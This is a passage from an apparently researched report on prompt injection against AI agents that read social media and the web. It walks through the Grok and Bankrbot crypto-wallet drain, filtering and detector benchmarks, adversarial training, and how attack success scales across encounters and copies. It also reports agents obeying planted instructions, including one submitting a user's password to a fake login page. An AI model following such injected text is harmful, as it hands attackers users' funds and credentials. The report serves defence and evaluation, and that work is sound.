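The evidence about readers is affected more. A person may have written some of the warnings, or told an agent to write them. Some of the visits to Zenity's page could have come from scripts that open every link they find. The visits are better evidence than the comments because they show that software fetched the page. But they can't show that a language model decided to fetch it each time.

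### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

The clearest case of an actual loss comes from X. On May 4, 2026, a public post led xAI's Grok and Bankrbot, a trading bot that accepts orders written in ordinary language, to move 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB out of a wallet tied to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000.

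Grok had a wallet because Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, creates one for every X account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet. In the reported sequence, the attacker wrote to Grok, Grok's public reply contained a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried it out. The attacker soon sold the tokens.

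In the Comet demonstration, an assistant mistook a stranger's comment for a request from its user. Here the attacker was Grok's user, and Grok produced more or less the text the attacker asked for. Bankrbot then followed an order from the account that owned the wallet, as its designers intended. The weakness was a confused deputy problem involving two programs, because anyone on X could get Grok to write something and Bankrbot treated the result as the wallet owner's decision.

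Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, but a complete rewrite left that block out. Bankr has since added a stricter block, and account owners can turn off transactions triggered by replies on X.

Accounts differ on how Grok's wallet came to have permission for such a large transfer. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. If so, a stranger could widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a token. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* more cautiously describes the attacker as having identified such a token in the wallet, and treats the token as only part of the explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* repeats the claim that the attacker gave the wallet the token, but qualifies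 it with "reportedly".

The original post is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The published reconstructions therefore rest on other posts from the time and on statements from Bankr, which has an interest in how people see the incident. The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, so it is not in doubt.

The attacker returned 80% of the funds, according to 0xDeployer, who said the remaining 20% would be discussed with the DRB community. At the reported values, that leaves a loss of roughly $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that kind of description, calling the incident theft and saying that the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details.

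This recovery depended on identifying one person afterward, which victims cannot count on. A bank can sometimes stop a fraudulent payment, but nobody can cancel a completed transfer of this kind without the recipient's help.

Grok and Bankrbot may have been involved in other losses. After a second breach at Bankr later in May, Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, suspected another attack that combined the two (AMBCrypto, 2026). The same article reports an allegation that somebody had earlier deceived Grok into asking Bankr to launch a new token and then withdrew the money from it.

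## Filtering by source, link and content

Source filtering spares people from judging each message themselves. Microsoft's Edge browser checks each address against SmartScreen, a list of known bad sites. Once Microsoft confirms that a site is a scam, it can block the site for every Edge user within minutes, according to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025). Link reputation covers addresses that nobody has confirmed yet, for instance by treating a domain registered yesterday with suspicion. Mail servers can spot forged senders because domain owners publish which servers may send their mail.

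Blocking a bad site protects an agent at least as well as it protects a person. When Microsoft's assistant Copilot controls Edge, SmartScreen still applies, and the agent can't click past the warning page as a person often can. Google uses Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites, to remove suspicious links from its Gemini assistant's summaries. A blocklist entry for the fake refrigerator shop in Li and colleagues' experiment would have stopped both human and AI shoppers.

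Domain filtering fails for both people and agents when the harmful text is on Reddit or LinkedIn, because all posts on a platform share its domain. This failure matters more for agents. Most lures for people have to lead off the platform, so a filter can still block the link when the person follows it. The Comet attack used no malicious address, so a filter would have had nothing to block.

### Blocked sites and approved sites

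The simplest source filter for agents blocks whole categories of website. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known pirate sites, while Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* lists adult content and gambling. These blocks rarely get in users' way because few people need an agent there, but they leave social platforms open. Wider blocks rule out more useful tasks. The pilot version of Claude's browser extension couldn't open financial sites at all, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, whereas the current version asks the user for permission.

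Microsoft keeps a separate blocklist of sites that are unsafe for Copilot to read, and can update it within hours. This is a close equivalent of a phishing blocklist, but it works on whole sites, so Microsoft would have to block all of Reddit to block one comment there.

An allowlist limits the agent to approved sites. Microsoft Edge has three settings for Copilot. "Light" lets it work on most sites without asking. "Balanced", the recommended setting, allows this only on popular, commonly trusted sites, and "Strict" requires the user's approval for every site. Microsoft does not say whether social platforms count as trusted. If popularity is the main test, Reddit and Facebook probably qualify, and Copilot could read strangers' posts there without asking. The strict setting wouldn't help much, since a user who has asked for a summary of a Reddit thread will approve Reddit.

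Employers can set stricter limits on which sites an agent opens. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommends starting the agent with a short list of approved sites, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive allowlist to organisations that handle sensitive data. An agent that can open only the payroll system and the company wiki won't read comments from strangers, but it also can't do tasks that need other sites, such as finding out which washing machine lasts longest.

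Anthropic advises ordinary users to avoid unfamiliar websites and those with "user-generated content from unknown sources". Taken literally, this advice rules out Reddit, X, YouTube comments and most product reviews, which are among the things people most want an agent to read.

A finer filter could hide parts of a page from the agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Google's agent doesn't see embedded content, such as adverts, from sites unrelated to its task. Google had built only a simpler version when Parker wrote. Even the full design would let planted comments through, because a Reddit comment comes from the same site as the thread the user wants to read.

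### Checking a link before the agent opens it

A web address can carry data as well as point to a page. An attacker can try to make an agent request a page on the attacker's server with the user's email address added to the end of the link. The server records the request, and the attacker reads the email address in the log. The user may not notice, because loading an image in the background is enough to send the request.

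OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough to protect an agent from malicious links. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. A very strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, the system looks it up in an index built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so ChatGPT may load it. If the address is not there, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. According to Parker, Chrome has a similar rule for addresses that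 its agent's model writes itself.

The check targets leaks through the address, and OpenAI says that passing it doesn't make a page trustworthy. A fake login page or a public thread with a planted comment passes if the crawler has visited it. The last step of the Comet attack would also pass, because the stolen code was in the text of a reply, not a link. The check presumably hinders access to addresses that are new or meant for a few people, such as a thread started ten minutes ago or a private sharing link.

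Users can give up more features for more protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off web connections, including live web access. Willison (2026) liked it but quoted OpenAI's warning that an injection in a cached page can still distort the answer.

### Votes, account age and author history

Software could filter individual posts by the account's age, the post's votes and what the author has written before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mention none of these signals in their descriptions of these safeguards, but they may use signals they don't disclose.

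Some evidence suggests that votes would be a poor guide, at least on Moltbook. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate about three comments from each of the site's 5,000 most active commenters. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (*r* = 0.03) or with karma, the account's reputation score on the site (*r* = 0.02). Most of the low-rated accounts were lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious. The model flagged only 18 injection attempts in 14,966 comments, too few to show whether votes can help identify attacks. Votes on Moltbook are also easy to rig, so votes from people on a better-run platform could be more informative.

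Chard and colleagues also built Cairn, a service where agents rate websites, tools and other agents, and look up the ratings before using them. Its formula shows a difficulty with judging new accounts. Each account starts with two counts, *α* = 1 for good behaviour and *β* = 1 for bad. A full-weight rating *s* between 0 and 1 adds *s* to *α* and 1 − *s* to *β*, and the evidence loses half its weight every three days. If *n* is the total weight of the ratings, the system computes

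- average *μ* = *α* / (*α* + *β*)
- confidence *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)
- score = *cμ* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

An unknown account scores 0.5. After one rating of zero, *μ* is 1/3 and *c* is 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458. The small drop keeps one malicious rater from ruining an honest account's score, but it also leaves a throwaway account caught planting one injection with almost the same score as an unknown account.

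In simulations, Cairn worked as long as dishonest raters were a minority, but failed abruptly once they were not. It identified 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad, but only after they had started giving wrong answers. A hijacked social media account is a similar case, because its honest owner built its history. Cairn also treats addresses that differ only in post number as one source, so it would rate a site's comments as a whole rather than the planted comment on its own.

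Letting the model interpret these signals is no better. According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, follower counts influence models inconsistently. Models also often judge a source's prestige differently depending on whether they are given its age or its founding year, although both convey the same information.

### Detectors that judge the text

A detector looks for injections in the text itself, whatever its source. It is usually a separate classifier that scans the text before the agent's model reads it. When it flags something, the software can drop the text, replace the page with a notice or stop the task. Chrome's detector instead runs at the same time as the model and blocks actions based on flagged content.

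Anthropic tested the safeguards in its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, which included better detectors and responses to detections. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for the later Opus 4.8 in internal tests. It doesn't say how much the detectors contributed to this lower rate, and it gives no false alarm rates.

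For false alarms, the best recent evidence comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark built largely by researchers at Perplexity. Its test set has 9,175 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections are real ones from pages that a browser agent read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Since half the pages contain an injection, the detection rates in this table follow from the published accuracy and false alarm rates:

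| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained on similar pairs | 92–98% | 1.4–7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% | 13.8–15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, excluding refusals | about 77–80% | 3.8–4.8% |

The ranges cover pages given to agents as HTML, as Markdown (a simplified text version), and as the outline that browsers produce for screen readers. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

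Of the collection's 32,187 real injections, 6,955, or more than a fifth, were on forums, social profiles or social feeds, whereas only 1.8% of those in the Common Crawl study came from user posts. This may be partly because an agent working for a user can reach pages that a public archive misses. The categories also differ, since not everything on a forum page comes from a user. The collection's share depends on what the agent's users opened and what its filters noticed, so it is not an estimate of prevalence.

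Asking a model to look for injections can reveal attacks that it would otherwise follow. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on detecting injections and on performing tasks that contained them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged it in the separate detection test.

Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 small detectors on text from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code. The table gives the share of injections that four of them caught when Liu set each to flag 1% of harmless text:

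| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard had trained on full examples from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. It had also seen most of the attack texts in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so that exposure didn't help. A detector for comment threads therefore probably needs training on comment threads that contain attacks.

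These results are for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also had an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The attacks succeeded on 93.6% of tasks without BrowseSafe-Guard and on 84.2% with it. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs to find only one that gets through.

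Content filters work better against careless attackers. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with unrevised injections, and many people who plant instructions on the web seem to copy a standard text without revising it. But a serious attacker can test injections on their own copy of a browser agent before posting anything. OpenAI reports that filters of this kind don't usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares detecting them to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

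### Why false alarms pile up

When attacks are rare, most of the pages that even an accurate detector flags can be clean. The Common Crawl study confirmed about eight injected pages per million. At BrowseSafe-Guard's best rates (98% detection and 1.35% false alarms), a scan of a million such pages would find about eight injections and flag roughly 13,500 clean pages. On Moltbook, where one study found instructions for AI readers in 2.6% of posts, about two-thirds of the detector's flags would be correct at the same rates. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Reddit or Facebook as a whole, so the share of correct flags there is unknown.

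Something like this seems to have happened in practice. The classifier in the browser agent that supplied pages for BrowseSafe++ flagged about 603,000 of them. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three AI models vote on the rest, which confirmed injections on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, the vote would have rejected nearly nine in ten of its flags. The developers may have made the classifier oversensitive to avoid missing attacks.

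False alarms also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. With BrowseSafe-Guard screening its pages, the Gemini agent completed 91.2% of harmless tasks, down from 97.9%, while the success rate of the original, unrevised injections fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. The filter can still be worth using, because a stolen account is far worse than an unfinished summary, but an agent meets many more clean pages than attacks.

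Some detectors are too sensitive to use at their default settings. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo tasks, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of harmless tasks and ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69%. One of PIGuard's false alarms was for a message confirming a password change. A single false alarm can block a whole task, and false alarms are more likely in a long thread. A false alarm does less damage if the software removes only the flagged comment. Gemini can work this way, answering from what remains after Google's classifiers filter out harmful material.

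Pages about prompt injection are especially hard to filter. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a Reddit thread on the subject, and several comments quote attacks as examples. The quoted words can be identical to a real attack, so a detector has to distinguish commenters who are discussing an instruction from those who are giving one. If the software removes the quotations, the summary misses the point of the thread, but if it leaves them in, the agent might obey one.

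*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the closest test to this. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1), but it flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they trained, and none combined an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on these texts. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the false alarm rate for ordinary posts should be lower.

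They also added harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples written for the test, but most false alarms on texts from public collections remained. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had more success with detectors that read a model's internal activity. Standard versions flagged 92% to 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16% in applications the detectors had trained on. False alarms stayed low in new applications too, but how many attacks the detectors caught there depended on the model and the threshold.

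When Liu gave the user's request to a small detector called Sheltron, its false alarm rate on AgentDojo rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so a detector trained for it might do better. The request could give such a detector the missing context, since quoted attacks are expected in a summary of a thread about attacks.

### Deleting text that people can't see

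Before the model reads a page, software can also delete everything a browser wouldn't display, without having to judge the wording. Almost 90% of the injections in the Common Crawl study and the added server scans were invisible to people, so deletion would have removed most of them.

Deleting hidden text would do less against comments, because a commenter can't hide text in most of the ways a website's owner can, and visible instructions or text in images would get through. A rule that deleted all spoiler-tagged text would have stopped the Comet attack, but it would also delete honest discussions of films. Some invisible text is also useful, such as descriptions written for screen readers, which an agent can use to learn what a button does.

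The software has to delete the hidden text, not just its formatting, because small models in the Common Crawl study followed injections most often in plain text. Simplifying a page can also make a detector less accurate. BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarm rate was 1.35% on HTML and 7.40% on Markdown, and the models' detection rates for three types of attack were 14 to 16 percentage points lower on Markdown. But Liu found that removing the markup from harmless software documentation reduced PIGuard's false alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6%.

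Anthropic instead describes using classifiers to look for commands in hidden text and manipulated images. This can keep useful invisible text, but it brings back the problem of false alarms.

### Removal by the platform

A social platform can delete a single comment for every reader, which no browser maker can do. It also has records of the commenter's account age and other posts. It could scan a comment once, when someone posts it, whereas AI companies have to check the text each time an agent reads it.

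False positives are probably a bigger obstacle to scanning than price. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove many honest ones, including posts that warn people about injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* relied on keywords because its researchers considered AI-based detection too expensive for 1.2 billion pages. But BrowseSafe-Guard costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, so scanning that many would cost roughly $216,000. The large commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested would cost at least $22 million.

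Moderators can remove visible scams that they find or that users report, but Meta's own staff estimated that in 2023 the company rarely acted on users' reports of fraudsters' messages. An injection is harder to report because somebody has to see the text, realise that it is meant for machines and think it worth reporting. A moderator who views the post in an ordinary browser may miss hidden text, as other readers do. Readers may take a visible instruction to an AI assistant for a joke, and the victim may not connect the harm with the comment.

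When users do notice something odd, they may report it to the AI company rather than the platform. Anthropic asks users to send these reports through the chat. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. In urgent cases, Google can block a text pattern with a quick configuration change before retraining its detectors.

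This is close to a blocklist for wording. Once the text has been discovered, it can protect all users of the product wherever that text appears, but an attacker can rephrase the instruction. Gavish gives no detection rates. Chen and colleagues found new combinations of attack type, position and goal in every quarter of 2026, bringing the total from 481 to 614, so such a list would need constant additions. Unless someone also tells the platform, the comment stays up for other companies' agents to read.

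## Training people and training models

When a lure gets past the filters, the outcome depends on the reader. Many employers train their staff to spot phishing, mainly through a required annual security course and embedded training. In embedded training, the employer sends harmless imitations of phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. The better this training works on people, the more agents lose by not having it.

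### What phishing training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports one of the most careful tests of such training. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to that email.

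On average, the trained groups clicked on phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of lure mattered far more: a message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had finished the annual training course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

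Employees closed between 37% and 51% of the lessons immediately, depending on the type, and completed only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had seen one without finishing it, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Each completed static lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. That could also reflect who these people were, since only someone who keeps clicking gets several lessons.

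An earlier trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees were shown a training page if they fell for one. This half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took a dangerous step such as entering a password 2,730 times, compared with 2,155.

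A questionnaire suggested a reason. Among those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people returned complete answers, so this is weak evidence at best. The trial also tested only voluntary training.

The evidence that training works is much stronger for what people know than for what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and measured effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. For knowledge and attitudes, *d* was 1.02, which is large. For behaviour it was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero or quite useful. According to the blog Leiden Security and Global Affairs, 33 of the studies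 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on self-reports.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports better results from a 12-month programme of simulated phishing with immediate feedback. The share of successful lures fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The study used randomised groups and adjusted for the month, but reports that this did not rule out every other explanation. One of the hospital's lures fooled 2% of people and another fooled 31%, so a falling rate may only mean that the later emails were less convincing.

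On this evidence, agents without a counterpart to embedded training would miss an effect of about two percentage points, much less than the claim about user training implies. But these trials measured what extra lessons add for people who had already heard of phishing. The hospital's control group still took the annual course, and the company in the earlier trial already ran an awareness campaign. Neither trial shows how employees would fare without any general wariness of strangers' messages, and that wariness may protect people more than the lessons do. The lures also came by email, where people may be more suspicious than in a chat with a friend.

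### How attack examples change a model

The closest counterpart for models is adversarial training, which means training a model on attack examples so that it learns to ignore them. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer collects attacks. People write some of them, and an automated attacker, which is itself a language model, writes others.
2. The developer plants each attack in a practice task, such as summarising a page of comments, and runs the model on the task several times.
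3. A grading program gives an attempt a high score if the model completed the user's task and ignored the planted instruction, and a low score if it followed the instruction.
4. The training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next. The choices behind high-scoring attempts become more likely, and those behind low-scoring attempts become less likely.

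Suppose a model attempts one practice task ten times and falls for the attack three times. Each attempt scores 1 if the model resists the attack and 0 if it falls for it, so the average is 0.7. One common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's score and uses the difference to set the size of the adjustment. Each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, which makes it more likely to recur, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, which makes it less likely.

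If the model passes all ten attempts, every score equals the average and the adjustments are zero, so the model learns nothing more from that attack. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of attacks that still work. The developer also needs harmless pages, because a model that learned to ignore every instruction on a page would be useless for following a recipe.

OpenAI has described its use of this method in general terms. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company's security chief as saying that the training rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions. Two months later, OpenAI found a new class of attacks on Atlas in internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger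 safeguards around it. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

Training a model has some clear advantages over training people. A model can't skip the training, and the improvement reaches everyone who uses the new version. But what the model learns may be narrow. The research on role confusion found that models resist injection largely by recognising familiar attacks, and a training set can contain only attacks that people or programs have already produced.

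### A security course in 1,200 words

A developer can also add written security advice to a model's instructions without retraining it, much like giving people an awareness course. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test of this approach on eight models, using 30 simulated office scenarios with email, a web browser and a password vault. Each model ran every scenario three times without advice and three times with a guide of about 1,200 words. The safety score rewarded models for warning the user and refusing the dangerous step.

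| Model | Safety score without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

In one scenario, an email linked to a fake Microsoft login page at an address made to resemble the company's own. Opus 4.6 opened the page, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it. It warned the user that the address was fake only after submitting the password. The average score on this scenario was 13% without the guide and 100% with it. One of the guide's rules is to check who controls a domain before opening the link.

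In another scenario, with no attacker, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that happened to contain database passwords. Without the guide, every model forwarded the notes every time. With it, six of the eight models reliably refused, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed in all three runs.

1Password sells a password manager and hopes that agents will use it to log in, so it has an interest in showing both that the problem is serious and that it can be fixed. It also wrote both the test and the guide. The guide doesn't mention the test scenarios, but its rules closely match the traps in them, so a test by somebody else would probably show a smaller gain. Meller gives two totals for critical failures, a fall from 65 to 2 and a fall from 287 to 10, and describes the second as covering all models and runs. He doesn't report how often the guide made agents refuse harmless requests.

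The biggest limit on applying these results to comment threads is that most of the scenarios were ordinary phishing, and only a few contained instructions planted for the model. In a phishing scenario, the guide gives the model knowledge it can apply to the user's request. An injection that passes for a user request is harder to handle with written advice, because the model must first recognise that it came from someone else.

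Even so, the results show that models share a problem the meta-analysis found in people, whose knowledge improved much more than their behaviour. Meller cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 found 99.6% of phishing sites when asked to look for them. In his own test, much newer models typed passwords into such sites while working on other tasks. A short text closed most of the gap between what models knew and what they did, whereas eight months of lessons at the hospital barely changed how people behaved.

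The timing probably explains much of the difference. An employee may have read the lesson months ago, if at all, but the software puts the guide in front of the model at every step of every task. This makes the guide more like the warning labels that Lain and colleagues tested on suspicious emails than like a course. The labels helped employees, who clicked 3,964 times on emails without a label, 1,427 times on emails with a short one and 1,289 times on emails with a detailed one. The difference between the short and detailed labels was not significant. Ho and colleagues mention a later, smaller study by Lain's group, in which training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again.

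### Test rates for recent models

Successful injections have fallen rapidly in the AI companies' own tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest improvements over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests were in resisting injections while coding, operating a computer and browsing. The Decoder gives some of the figures, including results from the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's results for the three versions of GPT-5.6, and VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

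| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 2.94% |
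| Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The rows measure different things, so we can't use the table to rank Anthropic against OpenAI. Only the Opus 5 browser test specifically tests web agents. Gray Swan's is a general injection test, and OpenAI's figures are averages over several test environments. The number of attempts also greatly affects the results, as the rows for Opus 4.6 show. An attacker who can try 200 times is much more likely to succeed than someone who pastes a standard text into a comment once.

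Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. By the method used earlier for the fake shop, it is compatible with a rate of up to 2.8%, assuming the scenarios resemble the attacks an agent will meet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that an absence of failures in the model's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

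GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better against direct injection, where the attacker types the prompt. It failed on about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct attacks, compared with about one in 27 indirect attacks.

Both companies have released newer models since. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but in some cases it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

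These gains don't extend to every model in use. In the outside tests of location described earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a standard injection far more often than the newest Claude and GPT models did. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may also still fail against a determined attacker, since attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them.

### Many encounters

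A small failure rate adds up when an agent encounters many lures. If the chance of failure at each encounter is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%.

Here *n* counts lures, not pages, so where an agent reads matters at least as much as how well it resists them. Researchers found eight injected pages per million on the open web. At that rate, an agent would have to open about 12.5 million pages to meet 100 injections, which would take more than 340 years at 100 pages a day. On Moltbook, where one study found instructions for AI readers in 2.6% of posts, it would have to read about 3,850 posts.

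Independence is also a strong assumption, and it fails badly in the results for Opus 4.6. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, but they needed 200. Presumably some tasks were easy to attack and succumbed early, while others resisted nearly every attempt. If an agent has resisted a particular lure 50 times, or has already fallen for it, it will probably do the same again.

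People's failures also cluster, but less than models' do. In the hospital trial, the average lure fooled about 12.7% of its recipients, and employees received about seven and a half lures each on average. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 64% would have clicked at least once. Only 56% did, because some people clicked repeatedly and others hardly ever clicked.

### Many copies

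If 1,000 employees each have a 2% chance of falling for any given lure, independently of each other, about 20 of them will fall for each one. The number will nearly always be between 10 and 30, so the employer can plan for it.

If 1,000 identical agents all fail on the same 2% of lures, the average is still 20 failures per lure, but one lure in 50 catches all 1,000 agents and the rest catch none. A company could run such agents for months without an incident and then lose every account at once.

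The average applies only if lures arrive at random. An attacker with access to the same agent can test lures in private, discard the 49 that fail and post only the one that works. The attacker gains much less from doing this against the employees, because no single lure fools them all and testing lures on real people risks exposing the attack.

Real agents lie between these two cases. Their position can be described by a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when either all readers fail or none do. The number of failures among *n* readers then has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With 1,000 readers and a failure rate *p* of 2%, the standard deviation is about 4 for *ρ* = 0 and 140 for *ρ* = 1. For *ρ* = 0.1 it is about 44, ten times the value for unrelated failures.

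Several things keep *ρ* below 1 for agents. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same agent can follow a page's injected instructions once and ignore them the next time. Users also give their agents different tasks, and how well a lure matched the task made a large difference in the persuasion experiments. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions or run behind different detectors, and companies use models from different developers. Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for agents in ordinary use.

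Employees' mistakes aren't really independent either, since one vacation-policy email can fool 31% of a hospital's staff in a month. But agents built on the same model almost certainly share more weaknesses than 1,000 employees do, and many companies use the same few models.

When agents share a weakness, their developer can repair them all at once. OpenAI replaced the model in Atlas without having to persuade anyone to take a lesson. An employer with 1,000 staff has to reach each of them, and at the hospital three-quarters of the lessons went unfinished. The concern with agents is how much damage an attack does before the developer learns of it and ships the repair.

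### Experience, colleagues and reports

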